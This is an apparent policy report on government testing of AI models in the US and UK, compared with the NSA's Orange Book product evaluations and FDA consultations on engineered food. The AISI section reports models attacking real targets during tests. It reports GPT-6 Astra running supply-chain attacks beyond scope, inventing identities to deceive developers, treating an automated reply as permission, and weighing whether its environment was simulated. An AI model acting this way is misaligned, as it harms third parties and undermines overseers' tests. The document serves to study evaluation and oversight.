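The proposal would solve only half of the problem, because the centres would be independent of OpenAI and Anthropic but not of the Defense Department. The department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors, and the centres already work for it under contract. A centre that told the NSA it was wrong would be contradicting its own sponsor.

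The argument over secrecy is easier to settle, because the order keeps the tests secret and the White House chose to keep the procedure secret as well. There is a good case for secret tests, since a published test can end up in a model's training data, and the scores then mean little. OpenAI worried about this with a public exploit-writing test, so it built a private version for Astra from more recent flaws. A detailed list of what the government considers dangerous could also help attackers.

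Companies can't take home a copy of the confidentiality rules, even though the order doesn't classify the framework. The only defence on record came from an official who told Axios that the White House doesn't have to "broadcast" everything that is unclassified. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that outsiders wouldn't know the criteria for evaluations or the reasons for their results.

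Secrecy also favours the companies that attend the briefings. Semafor noted that a developer outside them would struggle to decide whether to opt in, and Nolan reported critics' concern that Washington was quietly choosing who got a head start. Early access to a powerful model is valuable to any business, not just for defence. The federation wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. Published criteria would reveal nothing about the classified tests, and they would let a hospital or bank ask why it was rejected.

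The third criticism is that politics could distort the findings. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for leaving these decisions to nonpartisan experts. Other critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice thought treating model safety as a national security matter would encourage secrecy and make consumer protection, privacy and civil rights lower priorities.

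Others told the Associated Press that closer ties to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. In June, the White House got OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, a bigger concession than any CAISI is publicly known to have obtained by reporting a flaw. This gives their view some support, because an agency whose warnings reach the White House quickly has a better chance of affecting a release.

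CAISI's advice is useful to a company's engineers because it is technical. They have less reason to trust a finding if they suspect it reflects a quarrel between their employer and the administration. The public has a similar problem, and the halt in publication makes it worse because outsiders can no longer compare CAISI's assessments with what officials and companies later claim. If the White House wants the centre to have both influence and credibility, it could let CAISI publish again with little downside.

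## The UK AI Security Institute's tests in 2026 and its access to models

AISI kept publishing its test results throughout 2026, while CAISI stopped. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls AISI the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. But the models it most wants to test come mainly from American companies, which have no legal duty to give it access before release.

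### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

AISI has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023 and has had to keep making the tests harder. It began by questioning chatbots, then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

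Each challenge tests a single skill, whereas a real intruder has to combine dozens of them across many computers. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, which AISI estimates would take humans 20 hours. In the 2026 tests, the leading models could use up to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. AISI counts the steps completed, so even a failed attempt shows how far the model got.

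AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. (AISI's later comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol gives GPT-5.5 two successes in ten on a simulated company network.)

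Ten attempts are too few to measure small differences. If the two Mythos versions' nine successes had been spread at random across their 20 attempts, the newer version would have had six or more about 18% of the time. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system, provides better evidence of improvement. The April version never completed it, and the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. No other model had completed it, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

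Both networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no human defenders or defensive software, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. On the other hand, the scores were still rising when the models reached the token limit.

### The limited release of Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, it had already decided to restrict the model to selected partners through Project Glasswing. AISI published its results afterwards. It may have given Anthropic some findings privately before then, but it does not claim in its post to have played a part in the decision. Anthropic already had reason to be cautious from its own tests.

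The results for GPT-5.5 are further evidence that AISI's score did not decide whether Anthropic would release Mythos Preview to the general public. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the general public, with safeguards, although it finished "The Last Ones" about as often as the first version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back. Anthropic was probably thinking more about Mythos Preview's skill at finding unknown flaws in real software, which the simulation doesn't measure.

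AISI therefore most likely confirmed the decision rather than influencing it. Confirmation was still useful. Banks and hospitals deciding how much to spend on defence had more reason to believe AISI than Anthropic, because a company that calls its own product too dangerous to sell is also advertising how powerful it is. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes AISI's task as finding out whether Mythos really was a step change. AISI was well placed to judge this because it had given earlier models the same tests.

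AISI's work also suggests how long a limited release can give defenders to prepare. In July, AISI reported that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held for Mythos Preview, anyone would be able to download a comparable model some time between August and November 2026, whatever Anthropic did with its own.

### Unrequested attacks by GPT-6 Astra

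In July 2026, during AISI's cyber tests of Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the models took unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. AISI documented 19 such actions, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI attributes two actions to Sol. AISI had switched off cyber filters and turned on live internet access so that the models could download tools. It had told the models which systems they could attack but not explicitly how they could use the internet, and it later identified this omission as a possible cause.

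AISI then tested whether GPT-6 Astra would do something similar. It gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which previous attempts had failed and someone had apparently left the internet connected by accident. Other AI models generated the response to everything Astra did, so it could not reach any real system. AISI again switched off the cyber filters.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, meaning it got malicious code into software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra also invented identities to deceive the software's developers. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes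 took this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI had findings from this test by September 3, when it released Astra and included them in the system card. AISI published its account on September 28. The system card gives a lower rate, 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out, so the higher figure may come from a later version of the test. After AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs. Most of the problem therefore seems to be how Astra handles unclear limits, and a careful user can greatly reduce it.

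The main reason to doubt the result is that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly identified its surroundings as simulated, the test is much weaker evidence of danger. AISI responds that in earlier real incidents, models from other developers attacked after wrongly concluding that parts of their surroundings were simulated.

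OpenAI released Astra anyway and hasn't described any change it made because of AISI's findings. AISI's test did leave out some of OpenAI's protections. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, and at launch the company extended its monitoring for unwanted actions to all outside use in which Astra has tools. But OpenAI says it based that monitoring on its experience of running Astra internally, where it had tightened controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so the monitoring would probably have existed without AISI.

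In its launch-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI wrote that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but left out AISI's result, which points the other way. Both can be right, because OpenAI's evidence included a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in and a replay of about 54,000 coding tasks, while AISI's test was based on different incidents. On September 9, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere, and AISI had already found a case where it was not.

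### How AISI lost early access and got it back

AISI said in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release, but press reports that year described AI companies as slow to give it their unreleased models. In April 2024, it signed an agreement with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were also giving AISI unpublished details of their safeguards.

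On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a senior US official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

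Only one model is known to have been withheld from AISI, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations. In its announcement, as quoted by Enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, it added that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee earlier in September. He wrote that AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models and cited its test of GPT-6 Astra.

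Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to three models that the companies had launched on September 22: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Neither company confirmed that it had withheld these models from AISI, and both declined to comment on the request. The British government said that AISI continued to work closely with both companies and with the US government.

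The official's claim of a consistent policy is hard to reconcile with de Zoete's letter. AISI tested Astra before its release, which fits the policy only if US agencies had tested it first, and nobody has said publicly that they did. The security argument is stronger, but it applies mainly to restricted models such as Mythos 5.1. A model that can find unknown flaws is dangerous until defenders have used it to fix the flaws in their own systems, and every additional organisation that handles it adds some risk. AISI's July incident showed that government testers can lose control of a model too. But if a model is about to go on public sale, withholding it from AISI for a few weeks does little to protect American systems, and it means one fewer group of experts tries to break the model's safeguards before launch.

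The companies could legally have refused the request. But three months earlier the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's best models offline, so Anthropic had good reason not to provoke the administration over a British test.

On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. According to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had privately lobbied for the change, and AISI regained access to unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about the reversal, according to a Reuters report carried by the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

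The best evidence that access resumed comes from OpenAI, which said AISI had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's mid-November release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic has since given AISI access to Mythos 5.1.

### Zero Energy, and what publication adds

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a new simulated network called Zero Energy, and published the results on December 1. AISI had spent five months building the network with SpecterOps, an American security company. Unlike "The Last Ones", Zero Energy had strong defences and no planted route for an attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

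GPT-6.2 Astra solved the cybersecurity simulation in all 12 attempts. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

These results don't show that an AI model can break into a well-run company from outside. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the test's limits. A mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. One of Windows' built-in protections was off, and no security team was watching for intruders. The models' safeguards were also disabled. Even so, AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

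OpenAI says it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests and requires extra security checks for broader access. It doesn't credit AISI with either measure. The test's clearest public effect was on people who don't develop AI. Because of the results, the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on computer security, told them to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to fix known flaws within hours rather than days. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

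Private feedback to OpenAI could not have done that, but publication is a poor way to fix a model. AISI can't publish a working jailbreak without helping criminals, whereas it can give the developer the full jailbreak, as it did in 2025 when it helped repair OpenAI's biology safeguards. Publication has also tended to come too late to affect the release. AISI published its Mythos Preview results after Anthropic's announcement, its Zero Energy results about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and its full Astra findings 25 days after that release.

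Late publication can still put pressure on a developer's next release. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) compares AI testing with the US government's car crash tests, whose results are public. Buyers can use those results to choose a safer car. AISI's results are less useful for choosing a model, because AISI doesn't rate models for safety and sometimes doesn't name them.

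AISI also has a reason to soften what it publishes, because it depends on developers for access. Events in autumn 2026 suggest this risk is manageable. OpenAI included AISI's unflattering findings about Astra in its system card, AISI published a worse figure later that month, and OpenAI still gave AISI early access to its next model.

### Whether AISI should have legal powers

Parliament could put AISI on a statutory footing in several ways. It could write AISI's existence and duties into law, which would make it harder for a minister to close the institute or suppress its findings. It could also give AISI a right to demand models for testing, or a power to block a release in Britain. In October, Narayan was preparing amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the rules on how companies that run critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches. He also planned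 to say that AI developers couldn't be left to regulate themselves, but his proposals wouldn't change AISI's legal status or powers, or oblige developers to let it test anything.

The argument for a legal right of access is that AISI's present access depends on other people's goodwill. In September the White House interrupted that access with a request, and Britain regained it by lobbying. A developer with a legal duty to share its models could at least tell American officials that it had no choice. A law could also set a minimum testing period so that developers couldn't launch models while AISI was still testing them. Anthropic launched Fable 5 before AISI had finished testing it.

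Mythos 5.1 is the case that best supports such a law, but a law covering products sold in Britain would not have applied to it, because Anthropic offered the model only to organisations in the United States. If Parliament claimed a right to test models that weren't on sale in Britain, and the US government told the companies to refuse, they would almost certainly obey the US government. It could also issue an order instead of a request, as its June export controls on Anthropic showed.

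Compulsion might also reduce the quality of access. AISI's best work on safeguards relied on inside information and regular meetings with OpenAI's engineers. A law can require a company to provide a model with its filters off, but it can't easily make engineers explain where they think the filters are weakest. Companies that now treat AISI as a free source of expertise might start sending lawyers to the meetings. Compulsion would also create diplomatic problems, since Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

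A short, fixed testing period for models sold in Britain would probably be worthwhile despite that drawback. Developers want British customers and are unlikely to leave the market over a wait of a few weeks. Britain would still have to negotiate access to models that the United States restricts to its own organisations. Protecting AISI's freedom to publish should be easier, because it requires nothing from foreign companies. At present, a British government could stop AISI from publishing, as US officials did with CAISI.

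## Free security evaluations of computer products by the US National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the threshold for covered AI models under Executive Order 14409, has tested commercial technology before for companies that volunteered it. From the early 1980s to the late 1990s, the agency ran the Trusted Product Evaluation Program, which evaluated operating systems and other products for computer companies free of charge. The agency published a security rating for each product that passed.

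The Defense Department wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner 2015) gives the example of the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, which ran a mostly unclassified cargo and passenger service but occasionally had to keep a mission secret on the same system. By 1970 an expert panel had concluded that existing technology couldn't reliably keep classified data from uncleared users of the same machine.

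At first the Defense Department paid for secure systems of its own, but several of these projects lost their funding or support. In the late 1970s Steve Walker, a Pentagon official, promoted a plan for companies to build security into their ordinary products and for the government to evaluate them. He considered basing the evaluators at the agency now called NIST, but the department chose the NSA, which in 1981 opened what became the National Computer Security Center.

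### The rating classes

In August 1983 the centre published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, commonly known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover. The book sorts products into classes from D, for minimal protection, up to A1, and each class adds to the requirements of the one below.

The biggest step is between C2 and B1. In the C classes, the owner of a file decides who may read or change it. From B1 up, the system also enforces labels such as Secret and Top Secret, whatever the owner wants. A user with a Secret clearance can't open a Top Secret file. A program working with Top Secret data can't write to a Secret file, because a malicious program could otherwise copy the data where users with only a Secret clearance could read it.

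Chokhani (1992) describes what each class required, and Lipner gives the number of evaluations completed each year. Together they give this picture:

| Class | Main additions | Evaluations completed, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Logins and control over access to files, possibly only by group | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins, a record of each user's actions, clearing of storage before reuse | 32 |
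| B1 | Security labels that the system enforces | 28 |
| B2 | Modular design, a formal model of the security rules, penetration testing, a search for hidden leaks | 6 |
| B3 | A smaller and simpler security core, real-time alerts | 5 |
| A1 | Formal methods to show that the design follows the security model | 4 |

The counts include repeat evaluations of new versions. A hidden leak can be as small as one bit of information, such as when a user can't read a Top Secret file but can tell whether it exists. At A1, the proof covered the system's design but not its program code, because researchers could not prove the code correct for a system of that size.

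The centre's staff expected companies to start at C2 and then move up to higher classes. They informally called B1 "training wheels" for the classes above it, where they thought the interesting work would be. But 60 of the 76 evaluations were at C2 or B1.

### From proposal to published rating

A company began by sending the NSA a proposal. The National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluation Program Procedures*, in a version from the late 1990s, show that the agency assessed the company's finances and the product's likely sales as well as its technology. The agency accepted only American companies. The programme aimed to make secure products widely available, so evaluating a product unlikely to sell was a poor use of evaluators' time. The agency also collected sales figures for rated products twice a year to help it decide what to accept next.

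Another of the centre's guides, *Trusted Product Evaluations*, lists a memorandum of understanding as the last step before evaluation. The US AI Safety Institute also used this kind of document in 2024.

According to Chokhani, two or three evaluators first visited the company, preferably while it was still planning the product, and judged whether the design could reach the class the company wanted. Three to five evaluators then advised the company while it designed and built the product, explaining how the criteria applied and how particular design choices would affect the rating. This stage resembles AISI's work on OpenAI's biology safeguards, because the evaluators could influence a product before the company had finished it.

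By the late 1990s the NSA was giving less of this advice. It typically assigned two people, who worked mainly by telephone and through a shared computer system. It usually told companies seeking C2 or B1, the most common ratings, to hire private consultants instead.

Before the formal evaluation, about five evaluators spent seven to ten days checking that the product and its documents were ready. The NSA wanted this review to start about eight months before release, far earlier than the 30 days before partner release in the current framework for AI models. The evaluation team then took two or three weeks of training from the product's developers and wrote a detailed analysis, typically 100 to 200 pages. The team ran the company's security tests and some of its own. The company fixed any security problems they found, and the team tested again. A board of senior experts reviewed the work, and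 NSA management made the final decision.

The agency added successful products to its public Evaluated Products List and published a report on each one, such as the National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report Verdix Corporation VSLAN 5.0* (1990). It warned readers that its testing couldn't guarantee a product was free of flaws and that a rating was not a government endorsement. A company could drop out at any time, but the agency reserved the right to publish what it had found and to state that the company hadn't finished the evaluation.

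The government paid its evaluators, and the company paid for everything needed to make the product pass. Chokhani estimates that developing a trusted product took at least ten times as much time and money as evaluating it. The free evaluation therefore covered only a small share of the cost of a rating, and companies needed another reason to take part.

### Government purchasing as an incentive

Companies could sell computers without a rating, but the US government was one of the industry's largest customers and had also written the criteria. O'Reilly's *Appendix C. The Orange Book, FIPS PUBS, and the Common Criteria* points out that standards become important very quickly in that situation. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Procurement of Single and Connected Systems* (1994) also made it easy for officials to ask for rated products by providing wording that they could put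 into their contracts.

The strongest incentive came from a 1987 policy known by the slogan "C2 by '92", which required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Lipner thinks the policy worked. Most major vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, and eventually government customers had difficulty buying a commercial operating system without a rating.

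But the effect was slow to appear. The centre completed six evaluations in 1992, the target year, and five in 1993, then 17 in 1994 and 11 in 1995. The companies may have responded late, but the centre was also short of capacity. In mid-1992, 30 products had been accepted but not yet rated, which was about five years' work at that year's pace.

The policy also gave companies no reason to go beyond C2. According to Lipner, companies started no new products aimed at B2 or above after the change of emphasis. Agencies often asked for strong security when they invited bids, then waived the requirement when a cheaper and more modern product was available, so a company that had spent years on a high rating could lose the sale to one that hadn't sought one.

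Private customers could have made up for the weak government demand, but they had little use for labels like Secret and Top Secret. A bank worries more about someone altering its records than about a clerk reading a file above their clearance. Even the military had trouble with the labels; Lipner cites a Naval Research Laboratory experiment with a secure message system, which found that a system that strictly followed the rules was almost unusable. Companies that ignored the advice to move up from C2 were often right about what their customers needed.

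C2's main features, such as individual logins and control over who can open a file, are common today. Lipner leaves open whether companies would have added them without the programme. He concludes that the programme's costs outweighed its benefits, mainly because the government was too small a part of the market to change how companies built their products.

### IBM's RACF and Digital's VAX kernel

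In its first ratings, in 1984, the centre gave only a C1 to IBM's RACF, a product that added security controls to mainframe computers. This was an unwelcome surprise for IBM, because a 1982 draft of the criteria had named RACF as an example of a C2 product. Lipner couldn't find the official reason for the rating, but people at the time blamed RACF's failure to ensure that new files contained no data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this protection would slow the system down too much. ACF2, a competing product, had the protection and earned a C2 rating at about the same time.

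This is how a voluntary rating should work. IBM could keep selling RACF, but its customers could now see a specific weakness that the competing product, ACF2, didn't have. The rating hurt IBM only because ACF2 had done better. If neither product had included the protection, buyers would have had no reason to switch.

Digital Equipment Corporation had a worse experience seeking A1, the highest rating. In 1981 it had the idea of a security kernel for its VAX computers, a small core that would control all access to data. A feasibility study in 1982 was favourable, and a research prototype was running by 1984, but full testing at customers' sites began only in late 1989. The tests went well and the developers were confident of an A1 rating, but Digital cancelled the product in 1990 before releasing it.

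By then the VAX model it ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer ones. To finish sooner, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting office computers, and potential customers complained. Many customers were also replacing large shared computers with individual workstations. Digital could have fixed these problems, but it didn't expect to earn back the cost.

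Export controls made the decision easier. The State Department placed strict controls on operating systems in the B3 and A1 classes, which would probably have interfered with sales even to close NATO allies. These controls limited the market for the highly secure systems that another part of the government was encouraging companies to build.

Lipner was the Digital manager who cancelled the kernel, and he had earlier reviewed the Orange Book before publication. His history draws on inside knowledge, but he is also judging a programme in which his own project failed. Some of his colleagues thought the kernel would have found enough buyers, though Honeywell's experience suggests otherwise. Honeywell's SCOMP system earned the first A1 rating in 1985, but the original version sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that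 A1 would add at most 5% to the market available at B3, so the company aimed for B3.

### Why ratings came too late

High-assurance evaluations could take years. Developers started work in 1984 on Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military data network. It received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation.

A long evaluation was especially damaging because a rating applied to only one version of a product on specified hardware. The company had to freeze that configuration when it signed the evaluation agreement, and the NSA could end the evaluation if the product changed. If a company released a new version every year and its evaluation took three years, the rated version would be three versions old when the rating arrived. Customers would then have to choose between the rated version and the one with the latest features.

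Some of the delay came from a shortage of evaluators. The schedule that started the readiness review eight months before release depended on the NSA assembling a team immediately. If it couldn't, the product joined a queue, which the agency periodically reordered by defence needs and market share. Formal proof added more delay in the highest class. One early estimate was that a highly trained specialist could produce two to six lines of verified code per day. Fewer than 200 people had the necessary skills.

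Disagreements about the criteria also took time, even in the lower classes. The people who wrote the Orange Book had worked together for years and shared an understanding of its terms. Most of the evaluators who applied it had not been among them, and the final text no longer named real products as examples of each class. Companies and evaluators argued, for example, over whether a channel between two running programs was a "named object" that needed access controls. On their online forum in 1988, an evaluator defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant". The forum accumulated more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000.

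Companies and evaluators also often disagreed about documentation. The Orange Book required little of it at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on detailed design documents, arguing that they couldn't otherwise understand the products. Companies hired staff or contractors to write documents that their own programmers didn't use. The evaluators' demand was reasonable, since they couldn't responsibly rate a system they didn't understand, but the extra work was hard to justify to a company that wanted a moderate rating for an ordinary commercial product.

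In 1987 the centre introduced a partial remedy, the Rating Maintenance Phase, initially for products up to B1. The National Computer Security Center's *Rating Maintenance Phase Program Document* explains how a company could keep a product's rating when it revised the product. The NSA trained some of the company's employees to analyse each change and check that the new version still met the criteria. The employees then defended their analysis before the agency's expert board, which recommended whether to extend the rating. The company could update its product without repeating the whole evaluation, but its own employees now did most of the checking, and the first evaluation was no faster.

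AI developers replace their products much faster than computer companies did in the 1980s. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after GPT-5.6 became generally available. A rating that took even one year would usually describe a model that its developer had already replaced, though its safeguards may stay in use longer.

### Private laboratories and the Common Criteria

In the late 1990s the NSA and NIST began moving evaluations to accredited private laboratories, which charged companies for the work. Around the same time, the United States and its allies agreed on the Common Criteria, an international standard that replaced the Orange Book and its European counterpart.

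Because the NSA accepted only American companies, other countries had set up their own evaluation schemes, and a company selling on both sides of the Atlantic had to pass two evaluations. The Common Criteria solved this problem by having countries accept each other's results. By about 2015, 17 countries carried out evaluations and nine more recognised the results. The private laboratories could also hire more staff when demand rose, whereas the NSA's capacity depended on its budget.

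The Common Criteria was also more flexible because it rated a product's security features separately from the level of confidence that they worked. Each Orange Book class had combined the two, so a simple product couldn't earn a high rating without features its users didn't need. But separate ratings gave buyers more to understand, whereas a purchasing officer using the Orange Book only needed to know that B2 was better than B1.

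Private testing reduced the evaluators' independence. An NSA employee lost nothing by failing a product, but a laboratory depends on fees from the companies it evaluates and may lose customers if it gets a reputation for being strict. Accreditation and government oversight limit this risk without removing it. Under the White House Accord, AI companies choose their own outside auditors, who therefore face a similar conflict of interest.

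Early Common Criteria evaluations were as deep as previous evaluations. They still required extensive design documents and involved frequent disputes over interpretation. But in the late 1990s, independent researchers began finding security flaws in commercial products in large numbers, and rated products turned out to be no more resistant to attack than unrated ones. This is also a serious criticism of the NSA's method, which the laboratories had largely inherited.

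A likely reason is that the evaluators mostly checked that a product had the required features and a sound design, while attackers often exploit small programming mistakes. Chokhani describes code review as part of the evaluation only from B2 upwards, and most rated products were below B2. CAISI and AISI have avoided this weakness by attacking the product itself, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent.

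The countries that used the Common Criteria eventually decided that the detailed examinations had no benefit. In 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems, once the core of the NSA's programme, didn't improve security enough to justify their cost. It replaced them with narrow tests of specified features. These tests are quicker and leave less room for argument, but a product can pass despite a serious flaw in any part they don't cover.

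## US Food and Drug Administration consultations on genetically engineered foods

The NSA's evaluators examined computer products themselves. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees the safety of most American food, works mainly from the company's own test results when it reviews a genetically engineered crop. No law requires developers to ask for this review, but they "routinely participate" before selling food from a new engineered plant, according to FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties*.

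### The 1992 policy

In the United States, a company can usually sell a new food without permission, but it has a legal duty to make sure the food is safe. The main exception is food additives, which FDA must approve before sale unless experts generally recognise the substance as safe.

When companies began moving genes between species, FDA had to decide how these rules applied to the resulting foods. In a May 1992 policy statement, it presumed that engineered foods were generally recognised as safe. Open Casebook's *FDA 1992 GRAS Strategy* explains that the agency chose to look at a food's characteristics rather than how the developer had produced it.

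The biotechnology industry wanted some government oversight because it needed the public to trust its products. FDA's 1992 policy encouraged developers to consult the agency before marketing a new food, and GAO's *Genetically Modified Foods* (2002) describes the policy as a response to the industry's wish for oversight.

These voluntary discussions can lead to a compulsory step. Calgene added a gene for resistance to certain antibiotics when it developed the Flavr Savr tomato, the first engineered plant food sold in the United States. FDA had never evaluated the resulting protein in food. After consulting the agency, Calgene applied for approval of the protein as a food additive, and FDA granted it in May 1994.

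### From first meeting to closing letter

FDA published a procedure for consultations in 1996 and revised it the next year. As FDA (1997) describes it, a developer can meet agency scientists early to discuss what safety questions the food raises. After testing, the developer submits a summary covering the added genes, the proteins they produce, possible allergens and toxins, and any changes in nutrients.

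A team that normally includes a molecular biologist, a chemist, a toxicologist and a nutritionist reads the summary. Within four weeks, the team's chair asks the members whether the developer has missed anything. The team can request more data or a meeting with the developer's scientists. It then records one of three outcomes: it has no further questions, the food needs approval as an additive, or another issue such as labelling remains. FDA sends the developer a letter with the result, but the procedure sets no deadline for sending it.

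The FDA states that it "does not conduct a comprehensive scientific review" of the developer's data. It looks for unresolved problems that would force it to take legal action if the food went on sale.

### Three years for a purple tomato

Norfolk Plant Sciences, a British company, used two snapdragon genes to make a tomato produce anthocyanins, the pigments found in blueberries. The closing documents record no contact with FDA before it received the company's safety summary on March 3, 2020. Developers may skip the early meeting, but starting early can make the process much longer. FDA's *Biotechnology Consultation Agency Response Letter BNF No. 000007* records that another company began consulting about a slow-ripening tomato in March 1993 and submitted its summary 18 months later.

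In *Biotechnology Notification File No. 000178*, FDA scientist Zhu (2023) describes Norfolk's evidence. The company couldn't detect either snapdragon protein in the tomato's juice. It found that neither protein resembled known allergens or toxins, and that simulated stomach fluid broke both down within ten minutes. The tomato also contained the antibiotic-resistance protein that FDA had approved for Calgene.

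Norfolk then estimated that people who replaced every tomato in their diet with a purple one would get roughly as much anthocyanin as people who eat a lot of foods like blueberries. FDA made its own estimate from newer survey data and reached the same conclusion.

The check for unintended changes was less thorough. Norfolk compared fruit from five purple plants with fruit from five ordinary ones, all grown in a greenhouse. Four substances, including a natural toxin called tomatine, were 25% higher in the purple fruit. Norfolk noted that the levels were within published ranges, and FDA accepted this. But with so few plants, only fairly large differences would be distinguishable from natural variation.

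Norfolk sent more information five times, last in May 2023. FDA closed the consultation on June 20, 2023, three years and three and a half months after receiving the summary. That is longer than the 18 months to three years that officials described to GAO as typical in 2002. The closing documents don't show how much of that time FDA spent waiting for the company.

In its closing letter, FDA first states its "understanding" that Norfolk has concluded that the food is "not materially different" from other tomatoes in composition and safety, apart from the pigment, and that it does not need approval. FDA then states that, based on the information Norfolk has presented, it has "no further questions" about the food "at this time". It also reminds the company that it remains responsible for selling safe and lawful food, and warns that the label may have to disclose the change in pigment.

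FDA doesn't say in the letter that it has found the tomato safe or approved it. The words "at this time" also leave the agency free to act on new evidence. Norfolk Healthy Produce's *Executive Summary* (2025), in an application to the food regulator for Australia and New Zealand, nevertheless includes the consultation among the tomato's American "regulatory approvals".

### Who takes part, and why

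FDA lists completed consultations online but doesn't give a total. Agriculture in the Classroom's *New Plant Variety Background*, an undated teaching resource, reports that FDA has evaluated more than 180 engineered plant varieties since 1994. In March 2026 the highest file number on FDA's *Recently Published Biotechnology Consultations* was 202, and several numbers were missing. The total was therefore probably between 180 and 200.

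In a Federal Register notice (2001), FDA said it believed that every developer selling an engineered food in the United States had consulted it first. FDA can't prove this from its own files, because they wouldn't include a developer that never consulted it. But such a developer would have had trouble going unnoticed, because the Department of Agriculture oversees field trials of engineered crops and the Environmental Protection Agency regulates crops that produce their own pesticides.

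The law gives developers one reason to consult FDA. They remain responsible for the food, and whether or not they consult, FDA can go to court to have unsafe food seized, stop its sale or prosecute the people responsible. A developer would rather hear an objection while its crop is still in a greenhouse than after farmers have planted it.

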